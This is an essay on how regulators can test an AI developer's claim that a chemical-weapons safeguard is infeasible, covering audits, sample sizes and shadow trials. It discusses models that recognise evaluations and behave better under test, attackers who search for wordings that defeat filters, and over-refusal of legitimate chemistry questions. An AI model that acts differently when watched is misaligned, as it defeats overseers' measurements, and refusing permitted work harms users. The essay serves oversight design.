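A simple game shows what the argument about rivals implies. Suppose a safeguard costs each of two developers $10 million. If only one adopts it, that developer loses $20 million of business to the other. If both adopt it, each gains $25 million because a serious accident that would frighten customers away from AI becomes less likely. The table shows one developer's result, in millions of dollars.

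| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | +15 | −30 |
| Developer skips | +20 | 0 |

Each developer does better by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does. So both skip it and gain nothing, although each would have gained $15 million if both had adopted it. A developer can therefore be telling the truth when it says it can't afford the safeguard alone, and still be better off under a rule that binds everyone.

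Exempting one developer makes things worse, because the other loses $30 million by complying and then has an equally good case for an exemption. Once both are exempt, they are back at zero. The argument therefore supports a common rule, and a developer that uses it to ask for special treatment contradicts itself.

The rule also has to be believable. A $10 million fine for skipping the safeguard would work only if each developer expected the other to comply. If the rival skips it, paying the fine costs $10 million, while complying costs $30 million. A fine above $30 million makes complying the better choice whatever the rival does. Reliable enforcement also protects the company that prepared first. The court in the 1973 exhaust case feared that such a company would lose out if regulators gave way.

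A private pact could achieve the same result, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. They would also have no lawful way to punish anyone who cheated. A government rule avoids both problems.

It matters which companies the rule covers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each company's cost of making the product safer is the square of the improvement it contributes.

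Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, and each would choose to contribute 0.5 units of safety, for a total of 1. A regulator then makes the specialist alone responsible for ensuring that the total reaches 0.9. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.9. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9 because it saves more on safety than it loses in revenue. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies, and the rule has reduced safety from 1 to 0.9.

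Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both the developer and the business using its model could improve safety and leave both firms better off, because each could rely on the other to do its part. Their analysis doesn't include competing developers, so it doesn't directly test the argument about rivals. But their finding is a good reason to be suspicious when a developer asks the regulator to put the duties only on the businesses that use its models.

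### Small firms and foreign rivals

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies do sometimes favor rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow, as DuPont did with the phaseout of chlorofluorocarbons.

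The charge is about the motives of the people proposing a rule, but a regulator can partly test it by looking at whom the rule would burden. In Amodei's plan, the waiting period and the power to block training would mainly burden the leading developers, including Anthropic, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to protect those developers. Risk assessments and resident evaluators are more suspicious, because Anthropic can easily afford the staff and a new competitor may not be able to.

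Small companies have a fair complaint about fixed costs. Computing overhead grows with the number of customers, so a startup with few users pays little. But building a classifier might cost a startup as much as it costs Anthropic, and $29 million could be more than the startup's entire budget. Public funding for tests or a market in ready-made classifiers would reduce this burden. A startup that rents a large developer's model may also get the screening with it.

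A better exemption would cover models that tests show cannot give serious help with the harm in question, whoever makes them. Exempting every small company would be a mistake, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

Foreign competition is a better objection to a common rule, since no country can bind every developer. But a country can apply its rule to foreign developers that sell there. American exhaust limits applied to imported cars, and the EU's AI Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe. A developer therefore loses business only in countries without the rule, and its accounts should show how much it earns there. It is unlikely to lose many of those sales because of a 1 percent overhead.

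Long waits are different because foreign rivals could catch up during them. If American developers were six months ahead, a 90-day wait that applied only to them could halve their lead, and a rule on imports wouldn't affect research done abroad. The July letter's request for an international effort was a sensible answer, though an agreement would need a way to check that every country complied. A regulator could require cheap safeguards such as screening immediately, and require longer waits only if other countries do too.

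## How to run the test for an AI developer

A regulator can test an AI developer's infeasibility claim in six steps. It restates the claim so that it can be tested, obtains the full record of attempts, hears from outsiders, has an independent body repeat the work, runs a limited trial, and then decides. The later steps cost more, so the regulator should stop as soon as the answer is clear.

Suppose a regulator proposes requiring an AI model to answer fewer than 1 percent of requests for help making chemical weapons and to refuse no more than 2 percent of legitimate chemistry questions. A developer replies that this is technically infeasible. The example is fictional, but the statistics would apply to a real case.

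### Fixing the claim

The regulator asks the developer to restate its objection with a level, a date and a cost:

> By July 1, 2027, we cannot get our chat model to answer fewer than 1 percent of the listed requests without refusing more than 2 percent of questions from working chemists, even if screening adds 5 percent to our computing costs.

Deciding which requests belong on the list is harder, because many chemistry questions are useful to both drug makers and poisoners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 such questions that the testing company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing center. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use, and they often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was. If the regulator put the same kind of question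 on both the dangerous list and the legitimate list, no model could pass, and the developer's claim of infeasibility would be right only because the rule contradicted itself.

The regulator should have several chemists label each question independently, and leave out any they disagree on. The developer may push for a list of only the most blatant requests, which are easier to recognize and refuse. The regulator also has to decide how much help counts as an answer, and whether wrong answers count. On DualChem, models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent of the time.

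Nobody has to reveal a trade secret at this step, but the regulator should keep its own test questions secret. A Scale executive told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without getting better at the task. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to lead in writing safety standards, alongside government oversight. Their engineers know a lot about attacks, but a developer that writes the test questions can train its model on them.

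### The record of attempts

Next, the regulator asks for a record of every attempt to meet the standard, including the staff and computing it used, its results, and why it ended. The fictional developer's record might look like this.

| Attempt | Effort | Dangerous requests answered | Legitimate questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | 12 people for 5 months | 4% | 1% |
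| One strict filter | 6 people for 3 months | 0.5% | 9% |
| A cheap filter, then a careful one | 2 people for 3 weeks | 1.4% | 2.5% |

The developer could truthfully say that it tried three methods and none met the standard. But the third came closest with by far the least work, so the obvious question is why the developer stopped.

A developer could leave a nearly successful attempt off its list, so the regulator should compare the list with records of how the company used its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, includes such records in the access needed for a moderately thorough audit. It also recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without a good reason. Here, the regulator would presume that the withheld records would have weakened the developer's claim.

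Developers should have to keep records before any dispute begins. Aviation is a good model because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains, its software standards require documentation throughout a program's life. The paper also cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. A regulator should therefore interview the engineers as well as read their files. It should also penalize omissions from the records but not failed experiments, because engineers who expect to be punished for failures will stop recording them.

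The developer can reasonably keep its filter designs from the public. But under OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, companies would decide what to redact from their own safety reports, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She suggests that they file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and that someone else rule on disputed redactions. In the example, the public would see the table and the regulator would see the designs.

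### Evidence from outside the company

Suppose a rival tells the regulator that its model answers 0.7 percent of dangerous requests and refuses 1.8 percent of legitimate ones. The rival may have used easier questions, so the regulator should run its own test on the rival's model. That model may also know too little chemistry to help anyone make a weapon, in which case its success is weak evidence that a more capable model could do the same. To check for this, the regulator should compare how well both models answer difficult but harmless chemistry questions.

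Rival developers can test each other's models without seeing how they work. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems. For more sensitive evidence, they recommend "clean teams", people who may see a company's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest. The regulator can then tell the developer that another company has passed the same test without revealing how that company did it.

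Outside researchers may find weaknesses that no company wants to report, but they risk a lawsuit if they break a product's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. Employees and business customers are useful witnesses too. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the European Union's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

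### Letting outsiders repeat the work

If the evidence still conflicts, an independent body should repeat the developer's best attempt. The access it needs depends on what it has to find out. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, with rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
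| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in systems nobody sampled |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

A feasibility dispute needs at least a level 2 audit, because the question is whether the developer's record is accurate. At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word. At level 2, they rerun some of its internal tests and can catch it selecting only favorable results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Audits at levels 3 and 4 would test that assumption, but they were not yet practical in January 2026.

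Auditors could also test the wrong product, because a developer might accidentally or deliberately give them a model with a different filter setting from the one customers use. At level 2, auditors check that the two models match by comparing their statistical signatures. They should also be able to switch the filters off to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from a filter.

Auditors can work on the developer's premises, on monitored computers, or in a secure environment that lets them run tests without copying the model. The secure environment can also hide the test questions from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

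In the example, the auditors ask the developer's engineers to spend ten more weeks on the third method. The improved version answers 24 of 3,000 dangerous requests, or 0.8 percent, and refuses 2.6 percent of legitimate questions. The developer's claim now looks much weaker, but the auditors have not disproved it.

### What 300 clean trials prove

A developer or a regulator might prefer a smaller test. Suppose the model receives 300 dangerous requests and answers none. If its true rate of answering is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

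*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or 0.99 percent.

The model has barely met the 1 percent rule at the usual 95 percent confidence level. When a test has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

But such a small test also fails many good models. The table compares it with a test of 3,000 requests that allows up to 20 answers.

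| True rate of answering | Chance of passing with 0 of 300 | Chance of passing with up to 20 of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 74% | more than 99.9% |

A model that is twice as good as the rule requires would fail the smaller test 78 percent of the time. A developer could therefore be right that it cannot pass the test reliably, even though its safeguard meets the rule. The larger test is fairer to the developer and no easier to pass for a model that breaks the rule.

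The regulator also has to know how often the developer ran the test. A model that answers exactly 1 percent of requests has about a 5 percent chance of answering none of the 300 requests in a test. If the developer runs the test 20 times and reports only the best result, the chance that it can report zero answered requests rises to 63 percent.

The requests must also differ from one another. If the 300 requests are 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, and the ten wordings always succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then 9.5 percent, nearly ten times what the rule allows.

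### Attackers who adapt and models that recognize tests

Even testing 300 different requests only shows how the model responds to similar requests. Suppose one wording in 100,000 defeats the safeguard every time. A random test of 300 has a 0.3 percent chance of including it, but an attacker can keep searching, and once someone posts the wording online, anybody can use it. The regulator therefore needs another test, in which skilled attackers work for a set number of hours and report how long they took to first defeat the safeguard. The rule should also give the developer a deadline for blocking any method that becomes known.

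A model that detects the test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe models that show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated.

This also makes progress hard to judge. If a new version of a model misbehaves less in a test than the old one, but shows more signs of recognizing the test, some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

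Suppose the fictional model recognizes a share *s* of the test requests as tests and always refuses those. Then only 300 × (1 − *s*) trials provide evidence about ordinary use. If *s* is 0.9, that leaves 30 informative trials, and the upper bound is again 9.5 percent. If the model recognizes every test request, the test provides no evidence about how it treats real users.

Auditors can make the test harder for the model to recognize by copying the style and length of real conversations. Brundage and colleagues also want them to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is hiding what it can do. But the model may still notice a difference the auditors missed, so the regulator also needs evidence from ordinary use.

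### A limited trial

A shadow trial provides some of that evidence. The new filter runs on real conversations and records what it would have blocked, while the old safeguards still determine what is actually blocked. Chemists get the same answers they would have without the trial, and because the conversations are real, they contain no signs of a test for the model to detect.

In the example, the developer runs the filter in this way on 40,000 legitimate chemistry questions. The filter would have refused 1.9 percent of them, just within the limit, but 7 percent of those from pesticide researchers, because some pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents. The developer now has a narrower and more convincing complaint about the filter's effect on this one group of users.

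A developer could bias the trial by running it mainly on pesticide researchers to make it fail, or on high school students to make it succeed. The regulator should therefore choose the participants at random. It should also fix the length of the trial in advance, because otherwise whoever runs the trial may stop it when the results happen to look good.

A shadow trial can't show how people react when the filter blocks them. To find out, the developer could turn the filter on for a random 5 percent of users and see who complains and who rewords a dangerous request until it works. Outside reviewers would have to read some private conversations, so they should see only a small sample, with names removed. The published report needs to include only the counts.

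### Enforcing, amending or extending

The regulator can now enforce the rule, amend it or give the developer more time. To choose, it weighs the harm of wrongly granting relief against the harm of wrongly denying it. An amendment makes sense if the evidence shows that part of the rule is wrong. Here, the regulator might let the developer offer verified pesticide laboratories a version with a looser filter.

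For the rest of the rule, the developer has a fair case for a conditional extension. Its filter is close to the standard and improved quickly once people worked on it. The order might say:

- From July 1, 2027, the model must answer fewer than 1.5 percent of dangerous requests and refuse fewer than 3 percent of legitimate questions.
- By October 1, the developer must repeat the 3,000-request test and publish the result, along with the number of people working on the filter.
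- On January 1, 2028, the full standard applies. If the model fails, the developer must switch off its help with advanced chemistry until it passes.
- The developer pays a charge equal to whatever it saves by complying late.

The penalty for failure is mild enough that the regulator might use it, unlike the threat to close Chrysler in 1973. The developer also can't profit from the delay. But the extension shouldn't let the developer publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them if the final test goes badly.

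European lawmakers recently postponed some of the AI Act's rules unconditionally. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from August 2028. The new dates cover whole categories of products, and individual companies don't have to meet milestones to get the extra time. As a result, when the dates arrive, regulators may have little evidence of which companies used the time well.

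Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers often change their models and filters. Whatever the regulator decides, its order should list the changes that require a new test, such as a new model or a different filter setting.

### Who could do the testing

No existing body has the access, the independence and the staff to do all of this alone.

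| Tester | How it gets access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a safety case | It already has full access | It judges its own work |
| A private auditor | By contract | The developer usually pays |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | The developer can refuse |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now renamed | By agreement | It has little money and no permanent leader |
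| EU AI Office | By legal order | It has few safety staff |

A safety case is a good place to start, but someone outside the company has to check it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that Illinois requires outside audits of the largest developers. California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor.

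Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the checking under government supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. Several of them work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain from this arrangement. They do acknowledge its dangers, citing Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Khan points out that because the United States has only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

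The US center, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would need far more money to do that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If a level 2 audit costs $1 million, its whole budget would pay for ten a year. The British institute could afford about 80, but it too depends on developers' cooperation.

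CAISSI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. But ABC News reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The move might bring the center more influence and money, but it would also make it easier for politicians to change or suppress a finding. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government completed a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it.

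Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding. OpenAI has proposed making the center's tests mandatory before release, but Khan notes that the center could not block a model, and that a developer could release one if the center missed its deadline. If the center were too understaffed to meet its deadlines, developers could therefore release models before testing was finished. Anthropic's competing proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if the model failed.

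The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the five. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require access and order corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

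Accounts differ on how early the office can intervene. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models before release. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times article that found the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Such an exemption would limit the office's power over accidents during development, such as OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. One of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act complained that the EU had learned of that incident from a company blog post.

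The office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that uses these powers, and Uuk puts the office's safety unit at about 40 people in the fall. If each level 2 audit took four people six months, the whole unit could finish about 20 a year, with no time for other work.

The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, shows what can happen when an agency has legal powers but too few staff. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules. By 2022 it had finished six, all of them late. In December 2024 it still had 19 mandated rules to complete. Its staff peaked at 790 that year and has since fallen to 554. A firm regulated by such an agency may not need to win an argument about feasibility, because the agency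 may never issue the rule.

The best arrangement for now would combine these bodies. The AI Office can order a developer to give access, and the AI Act lets the Office appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Office should choose the auditors itself and, if lawmakers allow, pay them from a levy on all large developers, so that no auditor depends on pleasing the company it inspects.

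### Questions anyone can ask

Journalists and citizens can't see a developer's records, but they can still ask useful questions:

1. What level have you reached, and what level does the rule require? A company that gives only one of these numbers has not shown how far it has to go.
2. How many people worked on this, for how long, and when did they stop?
3. Do you already do this for some customers, or in another country?
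4. Who tested the safeguard, who paid them, and could they publish without your permission?
5. Did they test the version that the public uses?
6. How many trials did they run, and how many times did they repeat the test? If there were no failures, divide 3 by the number of trials to get the highest rate that the result fairly allows.
7. What result would persuade you that the rule is feasible?

People can also compare what a company tells regulators with what it tells investors, as the French judge did with Yahoo's advertising. Uuk mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, which will require them to publish detailed accounts of their business and its risks. A company that calls a safeguard unworkable in one document and a selling point in another should explain the contradiction.

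Anyone can run a small test of whether a model gives useful answers, which is safer than testing whether it gives dangerous ones. Suppose a reporter asks the fictional model 30 ordinary chemistry questions from a range of textbooks and it refuses to answer three. If the true refusal rate were 2 percent, as the company claims, three or more refusals would happen only about 2 percent of the time, so the result would be a reason to check the company's figure. If the model answered all 30, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent.

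In Europe, according to 高, any person or company can complain to the regulator, the AI Office, about a suspected breach of the rules it enforces. A complaint will be much easier to check if it includes the exact questions, the date and the model version.
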